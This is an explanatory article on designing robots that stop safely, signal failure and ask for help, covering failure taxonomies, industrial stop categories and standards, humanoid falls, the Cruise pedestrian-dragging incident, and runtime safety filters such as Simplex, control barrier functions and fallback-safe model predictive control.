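# Designing robots that fail safely and legibly and know when to stop and ask for help

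## What robot failure is and how robots are controlled

Robots that work near people sometimes fail. Most engineering effort goes into making failures rarer, but a second line of work tries to reduce the harm done by those that still happen. The robot should come to rest without hurting anyone, make it clear to people nearby that something has gone wrong, and call a person when it cannot go on alone. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) noted that robots in field environments often ran for only a few hours between failures. Hardware and software have improved since, but better parts do not remove another cause the paper identified. Mobile robots move through changing surroundings, where nobody is likely to foresee every way they can go wrong.

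A wheeled robot that carries medicines between a hospital pharmacy and the wards can serve as an example. Hospitals already use such robots, but this one is hypothetical. It has locked drawers, a screen, a warning light, cameras and a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby objects. A wireless network connects it to the hospital's computers and to a helper, the person who responds when the robot asks for help. On an ordinary day it may come to a closed door, unlock the wrong drawer, reach a corridor full of beds and visitors, or lose its network connection.

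### From sensing to movement

The classic way to control such a robot is a loop of three steps. First the robot senses, using readings from the scanner and the wheels to estimate where it is on a stored map and what is in its way. Then it plans, using a program that searches the map for a route to the ward and picks a speed and direction for the next moment. Then the motors turn the wheels. The loop runs many times a second, so each new plan uses fresh readings.

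Engineers can write every step of this loop by hand. For example, one rule might stop the wheels whenever the scanner detects something closer than half a metre. An engineer can go through such rules one at a time, ask what happens if the scanner sends no reading or if a glass door reflects too little light, and add a rule for each case. Hand-written programs still contain bugs and bad assumptions, but each is in a line of code that another engineer can read.

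A learned policy works differently. A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements, and a learned one is usually a neural network, a calculation with many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the output resembles a set of examples. The examples are often demonstrations. For *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) trained policies on 100 recordings per task of operators steering a cheap robot arm by remote control.

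A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) examines models in which each movement of the arm consists of seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The model produces a short sequence of movements, the arm carries them out one by one, and the model then receives new images. The network has no line of code for closed doors or bowls that look alike, so an engineer who wants to know what the policy will do in front of a half-open door mostly has to run it and watch.

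Kwon and colleagues tested two VLAs on 90 simulated tasks outside their training set and sorted the failures by instruction. In about half of the failing instructions, the policy misread a description of location. For example, when asked for "the middle bowl", it took the bowl in the middle of the camera image instead of the one in the middle of the row on the table. In roughly a quarter, the policy went for the wrong object, such as a can instead of the milk. In a little under a quarter, it reached the right object but moved too far, too little or too weakly. In the few remaining, it finished the first part of the task and abandoned the second.

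The same researchers also tested a real arm, whose policy had scored 95% at picking up and placing objects. After they moved the arm's base, the same policy succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts in each of two conditions with the original object, and in 2 of 30 with a new one.

One annotator sorted all the failures after they had happened. Still, the two models had nearly the same proportions of each kind of failure, which gives some hope that engineers can predict the broad kinds even where they cannot list the specific cases.

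### Failure, fault, hazard and risk

Honig and Oron-Gilad distinguish between "failure", "error" and "fault", which are close to synonyms in everyday speech. A failure is a degraded state of ability that makes the robot's behaviour depart from what is ideal, normal or correct. An error is a state of the system that can lead to a failure, and a fault is whatever put the system into that state. For example, a smear on the medicine robot's scanner (the fault) may leave a gap in the robot's picture of the corridor (the error), and the robot then hits a trolley standing in the part it can't see (the failure). If the trolley is elsewhere, the fault and the error are still present but no failure follows.

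Whether a robot has acted correctly depends on the standard used, and people disagree about that standard. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of a coffee-making robot outside the laboratory, some participants mistook the robot's tight grip on a cup for an error, although the designers had intended it. Muravyov and Cila (2026), in *Designing with Fallibility*, ask more broadly who gets to define failure. A supplier may count a delivery as successful once the robot reaches the ward, while a nurse who had to jump aside with a full tray would not. Anyone who counts failures therefore has to write down the standard first.

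Safety engineers also use the terms "hazard" and "risk". The International Electrotechnical Commission defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and gives crushing, cutting and fire hazards as examples. Electropedia, the commission's online vocabulary, defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm (*risk*, 2013). The European Union's Machinery Regulation defines both terms in much the same way but limits them to injury and damage to health. A moving robot is a hazard under either definition, and so is a drawer with the wrong drug in it, although the robot touches nobody.

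The definitions do not fix how to combine probability and severity. A common way is to multiply them for each kind of harm and add up the results:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

Here p is the probability of one kind of harm on a single trip and s is its severity. Suppose one robot bruises an ankle once in 1,000 trips and another hands over a dangerous drug once in 100,000. Their risks are equal if the drug does a hundred times as much harm as the bruise. Severity is the harder of the two to quantify, so a coarser scale is often needed. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite one in which a failure is benign if its harm is comparable to the benefit of the service it prevents, and catastrophic if the harm is at least ten times that benefit. On this scale, delivering a box of routine tablets late is benign, while delivering a wrong dose may well be catastrophic.

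### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Researchers also sort failures by what went wrong in the action, using categories from psychology. James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) divided human errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. Honig and Oron-Gilad reserve these terms for the people around the robot. Someone who presses the wrong button makes a slip, and someone who forgets to switch the robot off has a lapse. Violette, Wu and colleagues apply the terms to the robot itself in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026). They filmed a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in the bin.

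- **Slip:** the plan is right and the execution goes wrong. The gripper fails to open, and the arm pushes the bottle along the table.
- **Lapse:** the plan starts out right but gets lost on the way. The arm moves to the bottle and freezes for 15 seconds.
- **Mistake:** the plan itself is wrong. The arm smoothly picks up a reusable thermos and throws that away.

The medicine robot makes a slip when it clips a door frame, a lapse when it stands idle long after a corridor has cleared, and a mistake when it unlocks the wrong drawer. These labels are an observer's judgement of the robot's behaviour, because a learned policy may have no separate plan that an engineer could inspect.

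The classes matter because onlookers notice some more easily than others. Violette and colleagues had 326 people watch videos online and bet two dollars either on the robot's next attempt or on a coin toss. Confidence in the robot, on a scale from −5 to 5, fell by 3.4 points after the slip and 2.5 after the lapse. It hardly changed after the mistake with the thermos, and 42% of those who saw the thermos go into the bin believed that the robot had done its job. Far fewer people believed this after two other mistakes, with a stapler and a marker pen. The evidence for a difference between failure types was weak (a corrected p-value of 0.068 against a threshold of 0.05), and the viewers had no hospital routine at stake. Still, the thermos result shows that people can mistake a fluent movement with the wrong object for success.

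The failures Kwon and colleagues report roughly fit the borrowed scheme of slips and mistakes. Choosing the wrong bowl or carton is a mistake, and grasping an object a few centimetres too shallowly is a slip. By that classification, mistakes account for 72% of the failed instructions for each of the two models, so the failures that are easiest to overlook may also be the most common in policies of this type, at least when the instructions are new to them.

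### Four ways an attempt can end

In robotics, a rollout is one full attempt at a task, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that reach the task's goal. The success rate doesn't measure whether anyone was harmed along the way. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, therefore record both whether each rollout reached the goal and whether it was safe, which gives four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure.

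For robots among people the two kinds of failure need a slightly different cut. If the medicine robot unlocks the wrong drawer, breaks no safety rule on the way and logs the delivery as complete, a count of collisions and excess forces would file the trip under safe failure. The patient would disagree. The useful division is this one:

- **Safe success:** the right medicines reach the ward and nobody is worse off for it.
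- **Unsafe success:** the medicines arrive, but the robot forced its way through a crowded corridor and struck someone's heel.
- **Clean stop:** the robot halts, harms nobody, is visibly halted, and leaves the task in a condition that a person can take over. It waits beside a closed door with a message on its screen, and a nurse with a badge can open the drawer.
- **Harmful or silent failure:** someone gets hurt, or the robot neither detects nor reports the failure and so carries on or declares success.

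Both bad endings have happened, or nearly happened, outside the laboratory. *Expect the Unexpected* (2021) describes a security robot that ran over a child in a shopping mall in 2016 and kept going, and a delivery robot that got stuck on a pavement in 2020 until someone rescued it. Both robots failed at their jobs, but the second only inconvenienced the person who had to walk over and free it. Even a harmless stop can cause problems, though. If a hospital robot stops with its drawers locked and nobody on the ward can open them, the delivery is stuck too.

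A single success rate hides nearly all of this. Imagine two robots that make 100 deliveries each:

| Outcome | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 88 | 78 |
| Unsafe success | 2 | 12 |
| Clean stop | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful or silent failure | 1 | 9 |
| **Success rate** | **90%** | **90%** |

In terms of the risk formula, the success rate gives the total probability of failure, 10%, but not the severity of each failure or the harm done during successful trips. The comparison can get worse if the hospital takes its success rate from the robots' logs. If all the failures in the table's fourth row are wrong-drawer deliveries that the robots log as complete, A scores 91% and B scores 99%.

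The invented numbers have real counterparts. Benchmarks that check safety separately show many unsafe successes. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fifteen simulated policies with success rates above 90% still broke a safety rule in 18 to 28% of rollouts. On the failure side, two policies on Yu and Qiu's cheap arm closely resemble A and B. ACT and SmolVLA succeeded almost equally often, in 27 and 26 of 80 rollouts. Yu and Qiu also recorded how often a policy carried on as if an earlier step had worked, for example by moving an empty gripper to the target after a failed grasp. They marked this behaviour, which is close to silent failure, in 52 of ACT's 53 failures and 38 of SmolVLA's 54. The exact shares deserve some caution because the labels overlap, although the stated method allowed only one per rollout.

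Counting only violations would be no better, because a policy can keep its violation rate low by rarely acting, as *SafeStage* (2026) points out. For example, a medicine robot that never leaves the pharmacy will not run into anyone. The quality of failure includes how much harm a failure does, how visible it is and how easily a person can take over afterwards.

### Safe, legible, and asking for help

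A failure is safe if neither the failure itself nor the state it leaves behind exposes anyone to unacceptable harm. A robot's legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer what it intends from what it does. A failure is legible if people nearby can tell from the robot's behavior that it has failed and what it will do next. A robot asks for help when it sends a request to a helper who can act on it. A well-designed robot would fail safely, fail legibly and ask for help, but the medicine robot can do any one of these without the others.

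Suppose the network connection drops, and the robot rolls into an alcove and parks with its screen dark. Nobody can trip over it there, so the failure is safe if the drawers hold nothing urgent. But the robot has sent no request for help, and a passing nurse will assume it is charging.

In the crowded corridor, the robot may instead stop suddenly, flash its red light and show the words "path blocked". This failure is legible, since everyone understands it at once, but it is unsafe because the robot is blocking the route of a bed on its way to surgery and sends no message to anyone who could move it.

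At the closed door, the robot might send a request to the remote helper within seconds but keep pushing, with no light or sound. The request alerts the helper but not the person on the other side of the door, who gets hit when the latch gives way.

The robot can unlock the wrong drawer without any of the three. The nurse takes what is inside, and the screen shows a completed delivery. An alarm can help only if something or someone first detects the error, such as a barcode check at the drawer or the nurse.

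These properties also have different requirements. To stop safely, a robot needs brakes, sensors and a suitable place to stop. To make a failure legible, it needs lights, sounds or movements that people can understand. To ask for help, it needs a working communication channel and someone to respond. Losing the network can therefore leave a robot unable to ask for help just when it needs it. The Machinery Regulation on EUR-Lex requires that, with wireless control, a failed connection not lead to a hazardous situation, so the robot must be able to make itself safe before help arrives.

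## What counts as a safe state

A safe state is a condition in which a robot can remain without unacceptable risk to people. In factories, this has long meant standing still, because most of the danger from an industrial arm behind a fence comes from its movement. Stopping is less reliably safe for a robot that is carrying something, balancing on two legs or driving in traffic, because the stop itself can cause harm.

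### How industrial robots stop

Industrial safety standards distinguish three kinds of stop by purpose. A person who sees danger triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. A safety device triggers a protective stop, for example when a light curtain detects someone entering the robot's working area. A normal stop ends ordinary work, for example at the end of a shift.

A second scheme concerns the power supply to the motors. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories:

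- **Category 0:** the control system cuts the power at once, and brakes or friction bring the machine to rest.
- **Category 1:** the motors slow the machine under control, and the power goes off once it has stopped.
- **Category 2:** the motors slow the machine under control, and the power stays on so that they can hold it in place.

A category 0 stop can work even when the robot's main computer has crashed, but a fast arm may leave its planned path before it comes to rest. Category 1 can keep the arm on its path but needs the motors and their controller to work for a moment longer. Category 2 lets work resume quickly, but a fault could set the powered motors moving again, so something has to monitor the standstill. ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, therefore allows only categories 0 and 1 for the red button.

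The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, came out in a new edition in February 2025. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers the robot itself and draws on both of those documents. The second part covers the installed robot with its tools and surroundings. According to *The new standards for industrial robots*, a guide from the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions, an emergency stop must end all hazardous machine functions, and a protective stop must end those the safety device is meant to control.

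Each stop also has a default reliability requirement. For a protective stop, it is performance level d, which means the chance of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. For an emergency stop, it is level c, which allows up to three in a million per hour. The emergency stop has the weaker requirement because it is a backup that depends on someone noticing the danger and reaching the button in time, while the protective stop is often the only thing between a moving arm and a person who has walked in. Designers can depart from these defaults if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment.

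The new edition also requires a normal stop as a separate safety function. The robot must stop safely, for example without accidentally releasing its load. IBF Solutions says this should discourage workers from using the emergency button to end a shift.

Even in a factory, stopping is sometimes not enough to make a robot safe. If an arm pins someone's hand against a table and the brakes then lock, the hand stays trapped. The standard has a separate section on moving the robot without drive power, which someone may need to do to free the hand.

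Since 7 September 2026, manufacturers who follow ISO 10218 have been presumed to meet the matching requirements of the European Union's Machinery Directive. But the standard's first part excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. So the medicine robot's designers can borrow its types of stop, but they can't use it to show their robot is safe in a hospital corridor.

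### When switching off does harm

Suppose a robot arm uses an electromagnet to hold a 10-kilogram engine part 1.5 metres above the floor. If a category 0 stop also cuts power to the magnet, the part falls and hits the floor at more than 5 metres per second. In the safe state, the arm is at rest and still holding its load, so the brakes and the gripper must keep working. Springs can close both without electricity when the power is lost. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) quotes an ISO technical report that calls for this result: "loss of power does not lead to loss of load".

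A safe state is harder to define for a surgical robot's instrument inside a patient. If the joints go slack, the arm's weight may drag the tip through tissue, but if they lock, the tip stays still while the patient's breathing moves the tissue around it. The safe state also depends on what the tip is doing. A cutting instrument should switch off its cutting energy and keep still, but one clamping a blood vessel should hold on, because letting go could start a bleed. In both cases the camera should keep working so the surgeon can see, and the staff need a way to open the jaws and withdraw the instrument by hand.

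A car in a live lane cannot reach its safe state quickly. Braking gently from 100 kilometres per hour, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 14 seconds and about 190 metres. If the car stops in its lane, the traffic behind may hit it. The hard shoulder is safer, but to get there the car has to see, steer and brake through a lane change, possibly with one of those abilities already impaired.

These cases differ in whether the machine can safely stop working. A fail-safe system goes to a safe state after a fault, as the arm with spring-closed brakes does. A fail-operational system must keep working after a fault, at least for a time. The car must do so for the 15 seconds or more it needs to leave traffic, and the instrument that clamps a vessel must do so until a surgeon takes over. Many machines combine the two. The medicine robot's wheels can be fail-safe, but the lock on a drawer of urgent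 medicine must keep opening for staff after the rest of the robot has failed.

Fail-operational design costs more because it usually needs duplicate parts, such as a second battery or a second steering motor. Duplicates help only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose each of two steering motors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both motors, such as water in a shared connector, that chance rises to about 1 in a million. Giving each motor its own connector would then reduce the risk much more than adding a third motor.

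### Robots that fall over

A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so an emergency stop that removes power can cause an accident. Prather and Keller raise this objection to the existing standards in their report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE. Braked joints with the power off are a conventional safe state for a fixed arm, but engineers have to assume that a humanoid in a locked pose is unstable.

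Humanoid robots are heavy enough that a fall could hurt someone. Prather and Keller put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms. Some models were approaching 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms) by July 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Manufacturers at a trade show in Chicago said they knew of no one who had been seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. But Michele Silva, a safety engineer quoted in the report, warned that when such a robot loses power, "it can fall over and crush you".

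A rough calculation gives the scale. Treat a robot with locked joints as a stiff, uniform rod of length L and mass m that tips over around its feet. Its centre of mass drops by L/2, which releases an energy of

E = mgL/2

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Setting this equal to the rod's energy of rotation gives the speed at which the head reaches the floor:

v = √(3gL)

For a height of 163 centimetres, v is about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. Mass does not affect this speed, but it affects the energy, which is about 530 joules for the average robot and 725 joules for a 200-pound robot of the same height. From a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. Real robots bend, and their mass is uneven, so these figures are only orders of magnitude. Even so, the robot has little time to do anything useful, and anyone close enough to press a button on its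 body is close enough for it to land on.

Prather and Keller's report suggests a scale for how a robot behaves after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

- **Level 0:** all components lose power immediately.
- **Level 1:** brakes absorb the energy of the movement.
- **Level 2:** the robot curls up to reduce the area it endangers, whatever is around it.
- **Level 3:** the robot looks at its surroundings, then plans and carries out a quick move to a safe state. A higher grade of this level keeps enough power in the joints to do so after the main supply has failed.
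- **Level 4:** the robot always moves in such a way that a loss of power would not endanger anyone nearby, for example by holding poses from which it would collapse away from people.

At Level 3, the robot has to do the most just after a fault, which may have affected the cameras, computer or battery it needs to escape. Level 4 avoids this because the robot prepares beforehand and doesn't have to make any decisions when it falls. However, it has to give up some useful poses, and in a crowd there may be no empty side to fall towards.

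Neura Robotics, a German company, has chosen something close to level 2 for its 176-pound humanoid. Its founder, David Reger, told the Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance. If that fails, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. This would keep the robot from toppling at full length, though a folded robot can still trap a foot or a small child. Collapsing this way also requires the remaining joints to work. Reger's account is a manufacturer's claim, and Prather and Keller's group found no standard test that could confirm such a claim when it reviewed the field in 2025. The group's report proposes a test in which testers knock the robot off balance and measure the impact forces and its final pose.

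Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robot's arms on a wheeled base that also holds the battery, which keeps the centre of mass low. Agility also avoids it: its humanoids already work in a car-parts factory, but inside a Plexiglas cage. For robots without a cage, Prather and Keller describe a buffer zone with a radius equal to the robot's height. The zone would grow in the direction of travel. When someone enters it, the robot keeps both feet on the ground and nearly stops moving. For the average humanoid, the zone covers more than 8 square metres, and nobody could walk past the robot in a corridor 2.5 metres wide without entering it.

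The reliability of such a robot is also hard to measure. Performance levels are based on dangerous failures per hour, which suits a relay or a brake that wears out at random. But a humanoid can fall because the floor is wet or someone pushes it, even when every component is working. Prather and Keller's report concludes that balance is better expressed as a success rate in given conditions, and compares this with how car makers now analyse automated driving.

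*Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), a Russian news item, reports the publication of an international performance standard for testing how legged robots move on stairs, on slopes and over obstacles. Robots that do well on these tests may fall less often, but doing well doesn't limit the harm when they do fall.

The safety standard, ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO/CD 25785-1), is still a draft. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots, so the committee did not have to agree on what a humanoid is. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and by February 2026 more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, according to ZDNet Korea's report of a talk by Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing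 Automation, a US trade body. The text has since moved from working draft to committee draft, and ISO lists it as out for consultation within the committee. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that a wider round of comment and voting comes next, followed by final approval. Franklin said the target for publication was May 2028.

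Even then it will apply only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access. For robots elsewhere, ISO points to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots. Prather and Keller find that ISO 13482 calls for minimising falling and tipping but uses wheelchair stability tests. A hospital that buys a walking robot in 2028 may therefore still have no suitable standard for it.

### The minimal risk condition

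SAE International, which defines the widely used levels of driving automation, calls a safe state for an automated car the minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3, the car may hand over to a person in the driver's seat, who is then responsible for reaching that condition. At levels 4 and 5, the automated system must be able to reach it without a person.

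The definition does not specify where to stop, so the system has to choose based on its diagnosis of what has just happened. A car with a failing sensor might drive on slowly to a car park, while one with failing brakes might have to stop where it is.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

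Cruise and General Motors commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which appeared in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The analysis found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition out of traffic. One of the side cameras had the woman's legs in view, but the software did not recognise that a person was trapped under the car. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. Its recall report described the defect as pulling over after some crashes when the car should have stayed where it was.

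The steering, motor and brakes all worked, and the car carried out its fallback much as its engineers had planned. The fallback assumed that the space under and around the car was clear, which needs checking after a collision. Exponent considered that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

The risk formula from the first section makes the choice clearer. Let p be the probability that someone is under or against the car and s the severity of dragging them. Let q be the probability that another vehicle hits the stationary car and r the severity of that crash. Moving is the better choice only if

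p × s < q × r

Suppose dragging someone is ten times as bad as a typical rear-end crash, and that after an unexplained impact there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone is trapped. The car should then stay put unless the chance of a rear-end crash is above 1 in 10. That chance will usually be far lower on a city street at low speed, but it may not be on a motorway at night, in which case it is important to find out quickly what the car hit.

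Stopping in place is not always safe. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets of San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025 and got in the way of other traffic.

### What the designer has to specify

A single instruction to "go to a safe state" leaves the robot to work out which state is safe. The designer has to divide the task into phases and specify, for each phase, a safe state, the events that should trigger it, and the parts that must keep working long enough to reach it. The triggers should include faults and nearby hazards, as well as a lost connection or withdrawn permission, even though the robot may be working properly when those occur.

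Permission is withdrawn when someone with authority over the robot no longer wants it to continue. For example, a pharmacist may cancel a delivery because the patient has moved to another ward. In *Physical AI Safety*, an article for the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) distinguishes this from a fault or a hazard, since a safe action can still lack authorisation. Gill-Lakhowal also warns that stopping halfway through a physical action can create new risks, and therefore calls for approved exit states in which the robot may end an action it no longer has permission to finish.

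For the medicine robot, part of the specification could look like this:

| Phase | Trigger | Safe state | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving along a corridor | Lost connection | Parked in the nearest bay with the warning light on | Scanner, motors, brakes, battery |
| Halfway through a lift door | Lost connection | Clear of the door, inside or outside the lift | Scanner and at least one motor |
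| Drawer open, nurse reaching in | Pharmacist cancels the delivery | Wheels locked, drawer open until the hand is out, then locked | Hand sensor, brakes, drawer lock |
| Waiting on the ward with urgent medicine | Main battery fails | Wheels locked, drawer opens with a staff badge | Brakes, badge reader, a small second battery |

The first two rows have the same trigger but different safe states. If the robot stopped wherever it lost the network, that would be tolerable in a wide corridor, but in the lift door it would put the lift out of use. The specification also needs a fallback for each row. If a bed occupies the parking bay, the robot might stop close to the wall, and if its scanner has also failed, it should stop where it is.

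A lost connection raises a question of timing, because the robot only learns of it from silence. Engineers usually have the other end send a short message at regular intervals, and the robot reacts when none has arrived for a set time T. Suppose a remote helper is steering the robot at speed v when the network drops. If the robot needs a further time t to react and then brakes at a rate a, it travels

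d = v(T + t) + v²/2a

before it stops. At 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, a time limit of half a second gives a distance of 1.1 metres. A limit of 5 seconds gives 5.6 metres, during which nobody is steering. A very short limit has a cost too, since the robot will then halt at every brief gap in the hospital's wireless coverage.

A withdrawal of permission also takes time to reach the motors. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording how quickly it does so and who approved each exit. The proposed test withdraws permission at random moments and compares the robot's behavior with the approved plan. However, random withdrawals tend to miss short phases. If the drawer is open for 2% of a trip, there is about a 13% chance that none of 100 random withdrawals will happen while it is open. Testers should therefore also cancel deliveries while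 someone's hand, or a dummy of one, is in the drawer.

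## Keeping a safe state within reach

A fallback only works if it starts early enough. Suppose the medicine robot is rolling towards a person at 1 metre per second. It needs 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it travels 0.3 metres before the brakes act and another 0.5 metres before it stops, 0.8 metres in all. If the robot is 0.7 metres away at this speed, braking can no longer prevent a collision, even though it hasn't touched anyone and all its parts are working. Any plan that brings it closer than 0.8 metres at this speed is therefore unsafe, even if the person happens to step aside.

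### The point of no return

The recoverable set of a fallback contains all the states from which that fallback reaches a safe state in time. For the robot in the corridor, a state consists of its speed v and its distance d from the person. With a reaction time t and a braking rate a, a state is recoverable if

d ≥ vt + v²/2a

At half a metre per second, the robot needs less than 0.3 metres to stop. A wet floor that halves the braking rate increases the stopping distance at full speed from 0.8 to 1.3 metres. A person walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in the 1.3 seconds the robot takes to stop from full speed on a dry floor, so the gap between them has to be at least 2.6 metres.

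*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) defines the set of recoverable states for any robot with a fixed fallback. A state is recoverable if the fallback can run from it for a given number of steps without a failure and then keep the robot out of failure indefinitely. A parked cart meets the second condition, but a two-legged robot that is only momentarily upright may not. A robot in the set stays in it for as long as the fallback is in control, so a safety program only has to check one action ahead. If that action leads to a recoverable state, the robot can take it and fall back afterwards.

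In many tasks, failure becomes unavoidable well before any damage is visible. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) simulated an arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one attempt, the analysis showed that the red blocks' fall was inevitable from step 14. They had fallen by step 28, so an alarm triggered by a fallen block would have come 14 steps too late.

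### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex, high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee with a simple, safe one that typically just halts the machine. A monitor chooses between them. Engineers originally developed the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

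On the medicine robot, the high-performance controller could be a learned neural-network policy and the safe controller a short braking program. Ten times a second, the policy outputs a speed, and the monitor calculates where the robot would be a tenth of a second later. Suppose a person is standing 1 metre away and the policy keeps outputting 1 metre per second. The monitor accepts the moves to 0.9 and 0.8 metres. The next move would leave 0.7 metres, which is too short to stop in, so the monitor rejects it and hands control to the braking program. The robot then stops just short of the person, so a real design should add a margin. Nobody has to verify the policy, because the safety guarantee depends only on the brakes, the measurements and the monitor's calculation.

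*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) points out that that calculation is the hard part, because it has to separate safe from unsafe states. The paper's method predicts where another vehicle could be by assuming that it keeps its speed and direction for a short time. A visitor who turns round in a hospital corridor would break that assumption.

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the traditional design, the safe controller stays in charge forever after the first switch. The medicine robot would then stop working for the day the first time a visitor stepped in front of it. Phan and colleagues add a switch back to the neural controller and retrain that controller during operation. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also allows a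 switch back, once the system is safe and stable.

Engineers cannot always verify the safe controller in advance either, for example if it too is a neural network. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace this verification. In one of their case studies, neural network controllers prevent collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers occasionally output unsafe commands.

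### Correcting commands gradually

Simplex leaves the policy in full control until the last moment and then brakes hard. A filter based on a control barrier function can start earlier and correct less. The function, h(x), assigns a number to each state x. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For the medicine robot, a suitable choice is the distance left over after a full stop:

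h = d − vt − v²/2a

The filter accepts a command only if h doesn't shrink too fast. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a simple version of the condition for a controller that acts in steps:

h(next state) ≥ γ × h(current state), with γ between 0 and 1

Each step may use up at most a fixed share of the remaining margin. If h starts at h₀ ≥ 0, it is at least γᵏh₀ after k steps, so it never becomes negative. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the one the policy proposed.

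Suppose γ is 0.8 and the filter again runs ten times a second. At full speed, the robot loses 0.1 metres of margin per step, so the filter doesn't intervene while h is at least 0.5 metres, which is the case until the robot is 1.3 metres from the person. At 1.2 metres, h is 0.4. The next value must be at least 0.32, but at full speed it would be 0.3. If small corrections take effect at once, the filter only has to lower the speed to about 0.985 metres per second. A γ closer to 1 makes the robot start slowing further away, and a γ close to 0 makes the filter behave almost like Simplex.

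The plain distance d would be a poor choice for h, because a robot moving at full speed 10 centimetres from someone's leg would still count as safe. Both *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explain that the basic condition works only if the command directly affects how fast h changes. Brakes change the speed directly, but they change the distance only through the speed.

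A robot arm needs the same kind of condition but more geometry. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, put such a filter between a VLA and the arm, without retraining the VLA. At the start of each attempt, a vision-language model names an object the arm should avoid, and the program fits an ellipsoid around it. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, each with its own h for its separation from the hazard. In simulations with six patterns of hazard motion, the unfiltered VLA completed 63% of attempts but touched the hazard in more than half of those. The filter cut collisions from 66% to 27% of all attempts and raised the share completed without a collision from 29% to 50%. A real arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 attempts without the filter and 3 of 16 with it.

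The 27% collision rate is compatible with the method's proof, which assumes a hazard that stands still, exact positions and shapes, a safe starting state and continuous corrections. The deployed system could not guarantee any of these. The proof also assumes that a safe command exists. When Agarwal's program finds none, it carries out the policy's original command. This leaves the arm unprotected in the situations where the danger may be greatest. Even a simple stop might be better, provided that stopping is safe there.

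### Keeping a way out

A robot using model predictive control (MPC) plans a sequence of commands, carries out the first, takes new measurements and plans again. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) use MPC to keep a fallback ready in case a robot's vision fails.

The program calculates two plans at every step. The normal plan uses the camera to pursue the task. The fallback plan may only use sensors that don't depend on the vision network, and it must bring the robot, within a fixed number of steps, into a region where it can remain safe. It must also work for every gust of wind and every measurement error within agreed limits. Both plans must start with the same command, so after carrying it out, the robot is at the second step of both. If an alarm sounds, the robot can still follow the rest of the fallback plan.

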